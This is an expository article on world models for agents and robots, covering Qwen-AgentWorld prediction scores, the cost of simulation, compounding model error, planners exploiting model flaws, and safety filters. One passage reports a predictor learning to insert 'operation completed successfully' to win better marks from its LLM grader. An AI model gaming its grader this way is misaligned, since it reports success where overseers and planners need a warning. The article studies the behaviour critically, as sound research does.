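An agent can encode a world model without using it to choose actions. For example, an agent that is just a table listing an action for every goal and history could satisfy the theorem, and an engineer could work out the transition probabilities by comparing rows. But the agent looks up only one row each time it acts, whereas a planner uses its model every time it scores a sequence of actions.

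Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and they do not claim that the agent plans with it. The title of the conference version, Richens, Everitt and Abel's *General agents need world models* (2025), suggests a stronger claim. LeCun's guardrails need a model that the agent consults when planning, because the planner applies the guardrail cost to predicted states. The table agent has no predicted states, so there is nothing to apply the cost to.

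An encoded model could still be useful to someone other than the agent. Richens and colleagues propose extracting it from a capable agent and using it to check the agent's plans. This is attractive because the most capable agents would yield the best models. Their test environment had 20 states and five actions, which gives 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to recover. An environment with a million states and five actions has five trillion, so the method would need to become far more efficient before it could work at that scale.

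The same distinction separates two ways of improving language-model agents. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes methods that use prediction only during training. Practising predicting what each action will return changes the agent's parameters, but the deployed agent acts without making a prediction. In other systems, such as WebDreamer, a model predicts the result of each candidate action, a judge scores the predictions, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. According to *WMLLM*, most existing methods treat prediction as an aid and don't let it directly constrain which action the agent takes.

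### Can language-model agents predict what their actions will do?

Researchers can test LeCun's claim that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, has the most detailed results. The team recorded leading agents working on real systems and selected 2,170 of their actions. For each action, a model is given the session up to that point and the action itself, and must predict what the system returned. A second language model, GPT-5.2, scores the prediction against the real result for format, factual correctness, consistency, realism and completeness.

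The table shows marks out of 100 in four areas and the average over all seven, which also include phone, web and desktop interfaces.

| Model | Tool calls | Web search | Terminal | Software engineering | Average of seven areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld (397B) | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 57.8 |
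| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1 | 30.2 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 54.6 |

These scores rate the quality of the predictions, so an average of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of them were right. The models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. Claude Opus 4.6 took all the recorded actions in the tool-call and web-search areas, so its scores there, 69.9 and 29.3 respectively, come closest to measuring whether an agent can predict the results of its own actions. The low search score isn't very damning, because a person couldn't predict what a search engine will return either.

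Taken literally, LeCun's claim is too strong for agents that work with software. These agents can often predict roughly what a tool or program will return, but they are less reliable on the specifics. Of the five criteria, their predictions scored lowest on factual correctness and highest on format and consistency.

The scores are weaker evidence that a model can foresee harm. The test measures how well it predicts what the system will return to the agent, which can differ a lot from what happens to the system. On Linux, the command that deletes a folder normally prints nothing when it succeeds. A model could predict that empty output without knowing that the folder held the only copy of a customer database. The information it needs may be in a file it hasn't opened. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) argues that a real environment is often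 too large to fit in one prompt, so a model that predicts from a fixed prompt can miss information it needs to predict the outcome.

Most of the test also measures prediction only one action ahead. *WMLLM* cites studies in which language models predict well over short horizons but become less consistent over long ones. A harm that takes ten actions to develop is therefore harder to foresee than these marks suggest.

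Training on prediction raised the larger Qwen model's average score from 54.7 to 58.7 and a smaller model's from 47.7 to 56.4. Training on terminal sessions alone also raised a model's web search score by 11.8 points, so the model had learned something more general than how terminals format their output.

During training, the model also learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" because they earned better marks from the language model grading its predictions. A predictor with that habit would be a bad guardrail, since it would report success when the planner needed a warning. The team countered this partly by adding checks that a program could score as right or wrong.

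LeCun has a stronger case if his claim is about how agents are built. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) finds that current language-model agents have only implicit and fragmented world models, spread across prompts, model weights, stored documents, tools and control code. Engineers can't easily inspect or correct such a model. The Qwen test also doesn't include physical situations like LeCun's own example of a car skidding on a bend.

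Better prediction also does not automatically lead to better decisions. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that the two are different goals. Its method has the agent state what it understands and what it is unsure of, then builds the training material from those statements. Agents trained this way consistently outperformed agents trained only to predict the next output.

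## Why can an agent not simulate everything precisely?

Every prediction takes computation, even for an agent that predicts well, and a planner may make thousands of predictions for each decision. Precise simulation faces four obstacles: there are too many states to cover, there are too many plans to try, chaotic motion magnifies small measurement errors, and some physics happens at scales far smaller than the robot. Faster computers help a lot with some of these and hardly at all with others.

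### Too many states

A robot arm with seven joints has 14 numbers in its state, an angle and a speed for each joint. If an engineer divides the range of each number into ten, the grid has 10¹⁴ cells, and storing one eight-byte number per cell takes 800 terabytes. Even this grid is very coarse, because each cell covers 36° for a joint that turns through a full circle, enough to swing the hand of a one-metre arm by more than 60 cm. Dividing each range into 100 gives 10²⁸ cells.

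Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing a system's safe set, needs a number for every state. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain it with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One aircraft is under control, the other does the worst it can, and the method finds every state from which the first can't avoid losing separation. These states form the backward reachable set, and on a grid the solver finds them like this:

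1. It writes into each cell the distance to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it.
2. For each cell, it works out where the controls would lead a moment later if the disturbance (a gust, or a person's next step) did its worst. It reads the numbers stored there and takes the best one the controller can secure.
3. It keeps the lower of the old and new numbers.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing. A negative number then marks a state from which the controller can't guarantee safety.

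In the example of the warehouse robot driving toward a shelf, we ignore the delay before its brakes engage. The cell for a speed of 2 m/s and a gap of 0.9 m starts with the value 0.9 because the robot isn't touching anything. Stopping takes 1.0 m, so the value ends at −0.1.

Each round has to update the whole grid, because the value in each cell depends on its neighbours in every dimension. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates that a grid with 101 points per dimension has 10,201 points in two dimensions, more than 10⁸ in four and more than 10¹² in six, where one copy of the values takes several terabytes. Testing combinations of control settings can add another exponential factor. Seven motors with three torque settings each have 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations to test at every point.

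This limits the method to a handful of dimensions. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the limit at about five, and Wang and colleagues put it at roughly six on standard hardware in 2026. The model car in their tutorial already uses five dimensions, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. If the warehouse robot used the same description, one pedestrian would add two dimensions for position and two for velocity, bringing the total to nine.

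Some systems can be solved without the full grid. Chen and Tomlin showed that when a system splits into parts that don't influence each other, a solver can handle each part on a small grid and reconstruct the full answer exactly. For systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, a small matrix replaces the grid. For the arm's 14 numbers, that matrix would have 105 distinct entries. Real arms aren't linear, though, and moving one joint affects the load on the others.

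Without such structure, no algorithm can avoid the problem entirely. In *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (1989), Chow and Tsitsiklis proved a lower bound for any algorithm that approximately solves control problems with continuous states and random transitions. Under a smoothness condition, the number of queries it needs in the worst case grows as (1/ε)^(2n+m), where ε is the permitted error, n the number of state dimensions and m the number of control dimensions. With n = 14 and m = 7, the exponent is 35, so halving the error multiplies the worst-case number of queries by about 34 billion. The bound applies to computing the best achievable cost. Chow and Tsitsiklis also extended it to finding a good policy, but in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"* (2007) they conceded that their short argument for the extension was insufficient, although they still thought it was probably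 true.

### Too many plans

Model predictive control avoids the grid by planning only from the robot's current state, but it must then search over plans. With k actions available at each step and a horizon of H steps, there are k^H possible plans.

Suppose the warehouse robot can speed up, hold its speed, brake, turn left or turn right, and decides every 0.25 s. A two-second plan has eight steps, so there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible action sequences. A computer that simulates a million sequences per second checks them all in 0.4 s. A four-second plan has about 153 billion possible sequences, which the same computer would take 42 hours to check.

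Chance makes the search larger because the same sequence of actions can lead to many outcomes. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) presents a way to plan under this uncertainty without covering every state or outcome. From the current state, the planner uses a simulator to sample C next states for each action. It repeats this from each sampled state, down to depth H. Then it works back towards the start, averaging over the samples for each action and keeping the action with the best average at each state.

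The planner makes about (kC)^H calls to the simulator. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, so the method works even when there are infinitely many states. The planner only needs an average, which a few samples can estimate well even though they describe the range of next states poorly.

The number of simulator calls still grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, ten samples per action and eight steps, planning takes 50⁸ calls, or about 39 trillion. The proof requires far more samples. To guarantee coming within 1% of the maximum possible reward with a discount γ of 0.9, the agent needs a depth of 101 and about nine trillion samples per action, which comes to more than 10¹³⁰⁰ calls. Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, which reduces the running time to its square root, but that is still more than 10⁶⁰⁰ calls.

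They also proved that no planner can avoid the exponential growth if it can only query a simulator. Their example has two actions at every step and a reward at the end of just one of the 2^H possible paths, with nothing along the way to indicate which one. A planner needs about 2^H calls to find it. The same argument applies to safety if all paths but one end in a collision. At 40 steps, or 10 s for the warehouse robot, there are about 1.1 trillion paths, and checking a million per second could take nearly 13 days. Because the proof counts calls to the simulator, it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture about how hard computation is.

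Real hazards usually give clues. A plan that passes close to a person scores worse than one that keeps well clear, so a planner can improve its plan bit by bit without trying every alternative. In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) exploit another regularity with a planner that draws one common set of next states for each step. It evaluates all the candidate actions against that set, giving more weight to the states that an action is likely to reach, so the number of samples doesn't multiply at every step. With 1,000 states per layer, five actions and 40 steps, the planner makes about 200 million comparisons.

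Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that the computation their method needs can grow polynomially with the horizon, but only if the outcomes of different actions overlap enough, values change smoothly, and the sampled actions include good ones. The hidden path fails the first condition because its two actions always lead to different states. A robot choosing between two slightly different speeds on a bumpy floor comes much closer to meeting it.

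Finding a path can be hard even when nothing is random and the model is perfect. In 1979 John Reif proved that motion planning for a jointed robot among obstacles is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for all such problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but they haven't proved it.

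Reif's result is about robots with any number of joints. If the number of joints is fixed, known algorithms take time that grows only polynomially as obstacles are added. In practice, many planners try random poses and link the ones the robot can move between. They often find a path quickly, but when they don't, it remains unclear whether a path exists.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially fast. The rate is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. A prediction stays useful for about

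t ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose a stack of cartons starts to topple, and their motion as they collide has λ = 1 per second. If the robot knows their positions to within 1 mm and can tolerate an error of 10 cm, its prediction stays within that tolerance for ln(100) = 4.6 s. Each tenfold improvement in sensor precision adds ln(10) = 2.3 s. To predict a full minute ahead, the robot would have to know the starting positions to within 10⁻²⁷ m, less than a trillionth of the width of a proton.

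Perfect sensors wouldn't solve this either, because computers round numbers. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a simulation of positions around 1 m starts with rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ m. With the same exponent and tolerance, the prediction stays accurate for about 35 s. Each extra digit of precision also adds only 2.3 s.

Some motion in a warehouse isn't chaotic. If the robot misjudges its starting position by 1 cm, its predicted stopping point is also wrong by about 1 cm. For chaotic motion, frequent observation helps. With λ = 1, an error grows by only 28% in the 0.25 s between two plans, and then the robot measures again. This works only while the robot can still change course, so it doesn't help if an action taken now decides whether the stack falls on somebody ten seconds later.

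An agent can use extra computing power to estimate how uncertain such a prediction is. Weather forecasters run the same model from many slightly different starting states and use the spread of the results to judge how far to trust the forecast. A robot could do the same with the cartons and keep away from everywhere they might land. Errors in the model itself also build up over the steps of a plan, even when the motion isn't chaotic.

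### Fine physics

A simulation can also require a lot of computation because small details affect the large-scale motion. In turbulence, the standard example, large eddies in air or water break up into smaller ones, and the smallest turn their energy into heat. A simulation that resolves the flow completely has to include eddies of every size.

The Reynolds number, Re, describes how turbulent a flow is likely to be. It is the speed times the size of the object, divided by the fluid's viscosity. In the usual theory, which goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov in 1941, the largest eddies are about Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest. A grid fine enough to capture the smallest therefore needs about Re^(3/4) points in each of three directions, or Re^(9/4) in all. The number of time steps also grows as Re^(3/4), so the total computation grows roughly as Re³.

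For the warehouse robot, which is 0.6 m wide and moves through air at 2 m/s, the Reynolds number is about 80,000, and the smallest eddies are roughly 0.1 mm across. A cube of air as wide as the robot needs about 10¹¹ grid points, and simulating the 0.3 s in which the robot travels its own width takes around 5 × 10¹⁴ updates of single points. Doubling the speed multiplies the number of updates by eight. A car 1.8 m wide moving at 14 m/s has a Reynolds number 21 times as high, and resolving its flow takes over 9,000 times as many updates.

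The robot does not need this simulation. Air resistance exerts about 2 newtons on a 100 kg robot, while its brakes supply 200. A simple drag formula is enough, and the planner could even leave drag out. Gusts affect small drones much more, and a robot pouring a liquid may need to know where it will splash. Even in these cases, engineers usually replace the fine detail with an approximate formula or a measured average.

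### What faster computers buy

Better hardware helps with some of these four difficulties much more than others. The table shows how much a computer 1,000 times as fast would help in the examples above, assuming that memory improves as much.

| Cost | How the work grows | Gain from 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| States, at 100 divisions per dimension | 100ⁿ | 1.5 more dimensions |
| Plans, with five actions | 5^H | About four more steps, or 1 s for the warehouse robot |
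| Chaos, from the same measurements | Limited by the initial error | Almost no extra prediction time |
| Turbulence | Re³ | Ten times the Reynolds number |

Faster hardware helps most with turbulence, because the computation needed to simulate it grows polynomially. It extends an exhaustive search or a full grid only slightly. For chaos, the robot needs better measurements, and even measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend its prediction of the cartons by only 6.9 s.

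Small extensions can still matter in practice. Earlier applications of reachability analysis typically spent minutes or hours computing a table of safe states for the robot to look up while running, but such a table can go out of date when the floor gets wet or the wind changes. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to recompute the unsafe states while the robot is running. For a four-dimensional problem with 31 cells per dimension, it takes 16 ms on a workstation, or about 60 updates a second, and it can do 19 updates a second on a computer small enough to build into a robot.

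In one simulation, Weekly and Bayen used a two-dimensional version to direct six firefighting drones over a 20 × 20 km area. On a grid with cells 100 m wide, the solver took 4 ms to update its map of which drone could reach which place, using the current wind. The drones put out all three fires.

But the same solver needs 0.22 s for four dimensions with 51 cells per dimension, nearly seven times the time a 30 Hz control loop allows. If it took no longer per cell, it would need over 400,000 years for the seven-joint arm's 14 dimensions, even with 31 cells per dimension. Weekly and Bayen write that the exponential scaling is unchanged and that "we only move the constants".

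### What learned models cost

Learned models save work by changing what the computer has to predict. *V-JEPA 2* gives the most direct comparison for robot planning, between the model's robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, and Cosmos, which generates video. Both planned on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and refined their candidate actions over ten rounds. Success rates were measured over ten trials per task with a real robot arm.

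| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 800 | 80 |
| Planning time per action | 16 s | 4 min |
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% |

The latent model scored ten times as many candidates in a fifteenth of the time, taking about 2 ms per prediction instead of 0.3 s.

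Leaving out pixels explains only part of that difference. The part of V-JEPA 2-AC that predicts the next state has about 300 million parameters, while the Cosmos model has seven billion. The V-JEPA 2 team also adapted Cosmos to the robot themselves, and they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. A smaller or better-adapted video model might have done better. The success rates are also rough, since each task had only ten trials.

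Both models also planned only one step ahead, and each step moved the hand by at most about 13 cm. At the same speed, an eight-step plan would take the latent model about two minutes per action, even if it scored no more candidates than before. The team notes that here too the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, so the planner never had to work out the whole sequence. This is a simple form of planning at more than one level.

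Training also takes a lot of computing time. The team estimated that training its largest video encoder entirely on long, high-resolution clips would have taken about 60 years on a single graphics processor. Using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training cut this time by a factor of about eight.

Networks can also replace the grid in reachability analysis. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate the safety of states on test problems with up to 80 dimensions, far more than any grid can handle. But these estimates are not guaranteed to be correct. *ConDR* (2026) notes that neural methods of this kind recover the exact answer only in the limit as their error goes to zero over the whole range of states. *ConDR* therefore trains its network to err on the side of marking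 too many states as unsafe.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeatedly trained a network to keep a simulated race car on its track. The network from one run kept the car safe in only 94% of trials, while the networks from all the other runs did so in 100%. They also found that methods for verifying learned safety checks lag well behind methods for training them.

Weather forecasting is the best case for learned emulators, which are networks trained to reproduce the results of a simulation that takes a lot of computation. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, computes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. It learned from decades of past weather, reconstructed by combining observations with a conventional physics model. Its grid cells are about 28 km wide, and it learns the average effect of everything smaller instead of simulating the fine physics.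 Chaos still limits how far ahead it can forecast, and the physics model had to be built and run first to produce its training data.

### Generated worlds as simulators

Generative world models, which produce video of a scene as it responds to a user's actions, might avoid these problems, because nobody has to write down the equations or build the scene by hand, and the computation needed for a frame doesn't rise with the Reynolds number of the flow it shows. *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers published up to June 2026, compares the abilities of these models with those of conventional simulators. It finds that the models can already replace conventional simulators for interaction and control in some specific settings.

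The survey also lists persistent faults. Objects appear or vanish without cause, shapes gradually change over long sequences, collisions look wrong, and the same action can have different visible consequences at different times. The survey attributes these faults to the models learning which images tend to follow which others in their training data, rather than solving equations of motion as a physics engine does. A generated video of toppling cartons can therefore look convincing without showing where these particular cartons would land.

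Repeatability matters for safety checks. An engineer who finds a collision in a conventional simulator can run the same case again, change the braking distance, and see whether the collision still happens. If a generated world changes for other reasons between runs, the engineer can't tell whether the new braking distance changed the outcome.

Most of these models also provide no direct way to look up the state. Of the 163 surveyed papers that present a working model, only six let a user query the states of objects or their physical parameters while the simulation runs. A guardrail that keeps the robot 0.5 m away from people needs a distance in metres. If a video model supplies only frames, the planner has to estimate that distance from them, perhaps with a second network, which adds errors and computing time to every plan it checks.

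## How do small errors in a model lead to unsafe plans?

Any model that an agent has enough computing power to run is slightly wrong. These errors build up during planning because the planner bases each prediction on the previous one. The planner also compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, which is often one that would turn out worse than predicted.

### How errors add up over a plan

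The total variation between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. If 80% of walkers walk on when a robot approaches and the model predicts 79%, the total variation is 0.01. Suppose the model's predictions are off by at most ε in this sense for every state and action. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, work out what this means for a long plan by tracking how much probability the model and the real world still place on the same states:

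1. Both start in the same state, so their distributions overlap completely.
2. After one step, at least 1 − ε of the probability still overlaps.
3. Each further step keeps at least 1 − ε of the remaining overlap, so at least (1 − ε)^T is left after T steps.

If we treat a collision as a state the robot can never leave, the probability of being in that state after T steps is the probability that the robot collides at some point in the plan. The model's estimate of this probability can be off by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is never more than Tε.

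With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.63. Suppose a model is correct except that it leaves out a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step that somebody walks into the robot's path. It predicts no collisions over 1,000 steps, which take the warehouse robot just over four minutes, but the real probability of a collision is 63%. Lobel and Parr use a similar two-state example to prove that nobody can tighten their bound without further assumptions.

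Engineers would need an ε of about 10⁻⁷ to certify the predicted risk to within one in 10,000 over the same 1,000 steps. To show by observation, with 95% confidence, that even one kind of surprise is that rare, they would need about 30 million steps without seeing it, or 87 days of continuous driving. The bound also requires this accuracy in every state, including those the robot rarely visits.

Total variation is a poor measure of errors in position. If a model predicts that the robot will move exactly 0.50 m and the robot moves 0.51 m, the predicted and real distributions don't overlap, so the total variation is 1, the same as if the model had predicted 5 m. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) therefore measures how far apart the predicted and real states are. Its bound depends on a stretch factor L, the most that one step can multiply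 the distance between two states.

If ε is now the largest distance error that the model adds in one step, the total error after each step is at most L times the previous error plus ε. Adding this up over T steps gives

error ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 1 mm and L = 1.1, the error can reach 11 mm after the warehouse robot's usual eight steps and about 1.2 m after 50. With L = 1 it would be at most 5 cm after 50 steps, and with L = 0.9 it would never exceed 1 cm. The growth of existing errors also limits predictions of chaotic motion, but here the model adds a new error at every step as well.

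Both bounds assume that training has made the one-step error small in the right sense. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) argues that this assumption often fails. Engineers commonly train a model to output a single next state and penalise its distance from the real one, which doesn't make the total variation small. Suppose a person in the middle of an aisle is equally likely to step one metre left or right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is that they stay in the middle, where they won't be. A planner that uses this prediction may steer the robot along one side, where the person could be.

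Jiang shows that small distance errors are good enough when the value of a state changes smoothly with its position. Collisions don't meet that condition, because moving a robot 1 cm can bring it into contact with a person and so into the unsafe set. A guardrail cost that rises gradually before contact comes closer to meeting that condition.

There is now a bound for the kind of model LeCun favours. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks trained to predict latent states instead of raw observations. They define regret as how much less likely the chosen plan is to reach the goal than the best possible plan, and prove that on average

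regret ≤ 2Tc√R

where R measures the model's error in pretraining and c is a constant. The bound grows only in proportion to T, but because of the square root, doubling the length of the plan requires a quarter of the pretraining error to keep the same guarantee. The constant c is larger when some starting states are rare in the training data, so the guarantee is weakest when unusual situations matter. For plans of more than one step, the theorem also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, which isn't true of a robot among pedestrians. And regret here only concerns reaching the goal, so a plan with zero regret could still hit someone on the way.

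### Why search finds the errors

These bounds apply to any plan, including one picked at random. Using a planner is riskier than picking at random, because a planner scores many plans and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed. On average, the top-scoring plan will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. One planner described earlier scored 9,000 plans for each decision. With that many, the top-scoring plan will look about 3.8 standard deviations better than it is.

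Small model errors can defeat a guardrail when a planner compares many plans. Suppose a robot must stay 0.5 m from a person, but all 100 plans it considers would really pass at 0.3 m. If the model's errors in predicting clearance have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, each plan has a 2.3% chance of wrongly appearing to comply. If the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one plan will appear to comply, and the planner will choose from those that do. Real plans resemble one another, so their errors aren't independent and the effect is usually smaller. But a search that keeps refining its best candidates can converge on plans for which the model is badly wrong.

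When an agent's plans exploit flaws in its model, researchers call it model exploitation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that more planning inside a flawed model may lead to more exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real world. The paper proves that on any sufficiently rich set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all the same. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

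The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If a change raises the predicted reward but lowers the real reward, the model ranks the policies before and after it in the wrong order. If no such change exists for any policy, the predicted and real rewards must rank all policies the same way.

The theorem doesn't show that the wrongly ranked policies differ by enough to matter, or that a planner will find them. The paper therefore also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before large reversals become possible. Let g be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε again be the total variation error per step. No reversal larger than g can occur if the planning horizon is shorter than about

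√(g/ε)

Here, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With g = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the agent can safely plan about ten steps ahead. For 100 steps, ε has to fall to 0.00001. The required accuracy grows with the square of the horizon because an early mistake can reduce the reward at every later step.

### When planning is worse than not planning

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared planners that used different models of the same small world, a simulated software team that can ship features, fix bugs or tidy its code. Shipping adds "debt" (messy code), which later causes bugs. The score after 12 steps is the number of features shipped, minus the bugs, minus half the debt.

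One of the models was a program that a language model wrote from a description of the rules and the team checked before use. The planner tried every sequence of three actions in this program, carried out the first action of the best sequence in the real simulation, and planned again. It scored 7.5, the same as a planner that used the real simulation as its model. A fixed reactive rule scored 5.0 and random actions averaged 3.8. When a language model predicted each next state directly, the planner scored 0.0.

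Wrong predictions may not be the only cause of that zero. When the language model's reply couldn't be read as a state, the software treated the action as having changed nothing, so the score reflects both wrong predictions and unreadable ones. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge this but maintain that, either way, planning with an unverified model was worse than not planning. This planner also looked only two steps ahead, because its predictions took 86 s per episode, compared with 0.03 s for the program. A shorter search could lower the score by itself, since the harm from debt comes later, and the comparison doesn't include the exact program at a depth of two. The predictor was a small model running on a laptop, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

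In a second comparison, the team trained several simpler models on 10,000 recorded transitions each and planned with them. This comparison doesn't depend on reading a language model's replies.

| Model | Single steps predicted exactly | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Verified program | 100% | 7.5 |
| Lookup table | 100% | 5.7 |
| Koopman model (linear in transformed coordinates) | 75% | 5.6 |
| Neural network | 70% | −2.6 |
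| Linear model | 46% | −7.4 |

The neural network predicted single steps almost as well as the Koopman model but scored 8.2 points lower. The lookup table predicted single steps much better than the Koopman model but scored about the same. One-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will plan with a model. Schwoebel and colleagues say the negative scores occurred because the search led the agent into states missing from the training data.

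The verified program was built from written rules. When language models had to infer the rules from recorded transitions, their programs got at most 43% of the test cases right, and larger models did no better. A warehouse robot could therefore use exact code to model its own brakes, but not to model pedestrians, whose behavior has to be inferred from observation.

### Replanning and shorter predictions

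The simplest remedy is to replan often. A robot that measures its position every 0.25 s discards the errors accumulated in its last prediction, so they don't grow to 1.2 m over 50 steps. This is much of why model predictive control works with imperfect models.

But replanning doesn't correct an error that the model repeats each time. Suppose the warehouse robot's model predicts that braking will slow it by 2 m/s every second, but on a wet floor it slows by only 1 m/s. The robot drives at 2 m/s towards a stationary pallet and applies the brakes 1.5 m away, which is the stopping distance its model predicts. The brakes take 0.25 s to engage, which leaves 1.0 m for slowing down. The robot soon detects that it isn't slowing enough, but it's already braking as hard as it can, and it hits the pallet at 1.4 m/s.

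Engineers can also make the predictions shorter. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) describes model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains a policy on short imagined sequences that start from states the agent has actually visited, so errors have less time to build up.

However, a short prediction can be accurate over its whole length and still miss a hazard that comes later, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. A planner can add a critic's estimate of what happens afterwards, but the critic needs examples of failures to learn from.

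### Models that report their own uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to differ more where they have little data, so a planner can use disagreement as a warning. PETS, a well-known method, samples possible futures from several models to carry this uncertainty through the whole plan.

The next step is to make uncertain plans less attractive. A method called MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

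score = predicted reward − λ × estimated uncertainty

where the designer chooses λ. A related method, MOReL, treats very uncertain transitions as leading to a bad state that the agent can't leave, so the planner avoids them.

In the clearance example, the planner could subtract 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.25 m, from every predicted clearance. The chance that any of the 100 unsafe plans passes the check would fall from 90% to about one in 3,000. But a safe plan with a real clearance of 0.75 m would now fail the check half the time.

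The penalty works only if the uncertainty estimate is right. If the planner uses a standard deviation of 0.05 m when the true value is 0.1 m, it subtracts half as much as it should, and the chance of accepting an unsafe plan rises to about one in 18. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance. They add that estimates can be right on average but wrong for the plans a planner selects, because it favours predictions that look unusually good.

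The models in an ensemble can also all make the same error. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. A safety filter based on ensemble disagreement detected nothing, and the car crashed. The models had all learned the same motion from the same data, so they made the same wrong prediction. Schwoebel and colleagues had more success with voting among 30 programs, which caught every error in their tests, but they call it "a screen, not a proof" because all the programs could contain the same misreading of an ambiguous rule.

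### Becoming cautious when predictions fail

Cao and Bansal instead track the model's recent prediction errors. At each step, their filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the latest camera image. It uses these errors to set the size of a region around the next prediction, searches for the most dangerous state in that region, and switches to a fallback policy if that state is too risky. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors jumped, the region grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

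In another test, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images reached the model ten steps late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best earlier filter. All the filters rescued a significant number of undisturbed throws.

The method can respond to an error only after detecting it, so it can't prevent a failure caused by the first bad prediction. Cao and Bansal say that it provides no formal safety guarantee, but they do prove a limit on how often the prediction error falls outside the filter's region. With the settings for the real arm, that limit is 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks over longer runs, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. This limit is too weak to certify much, so the main evidence for the method is experimental.

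Too much caution also causes problems. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the model of a simulated arm, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures, but it treated so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Their own filter failed somewhat more often but completed more tasks. Stalling is acceptable for an arm holding a globe above a shelf, but it can be dangerous for a car on a level crossing.

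An agent can also ask a person when its model may be wrong. This suits a software agent about to delete a database, because the database stays intact while the agent waits. The warehouse robot would travel 10 m in the five seconds a person might take to answer, so it has to stop before asking. To stop in time, it still has to predict its own braking accurately.

### A criterion for trusting a model

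All these remedies leave open how much error is too much. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, answer this separately for each decision. The agent has a reference action, which it would take without the model's advice, and a candidate action that the model recommends. It switches to the candidate only if

S − B − ξ > 0

where S is the candidate's predicted advantage, B is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that advantage, and ξ allows for error in estimating S, for example from too few simulated futures. Otherwise it keeps the reference action. If the candidate looks promising but B is too large, the agent collects more evidence about that particular prediction.

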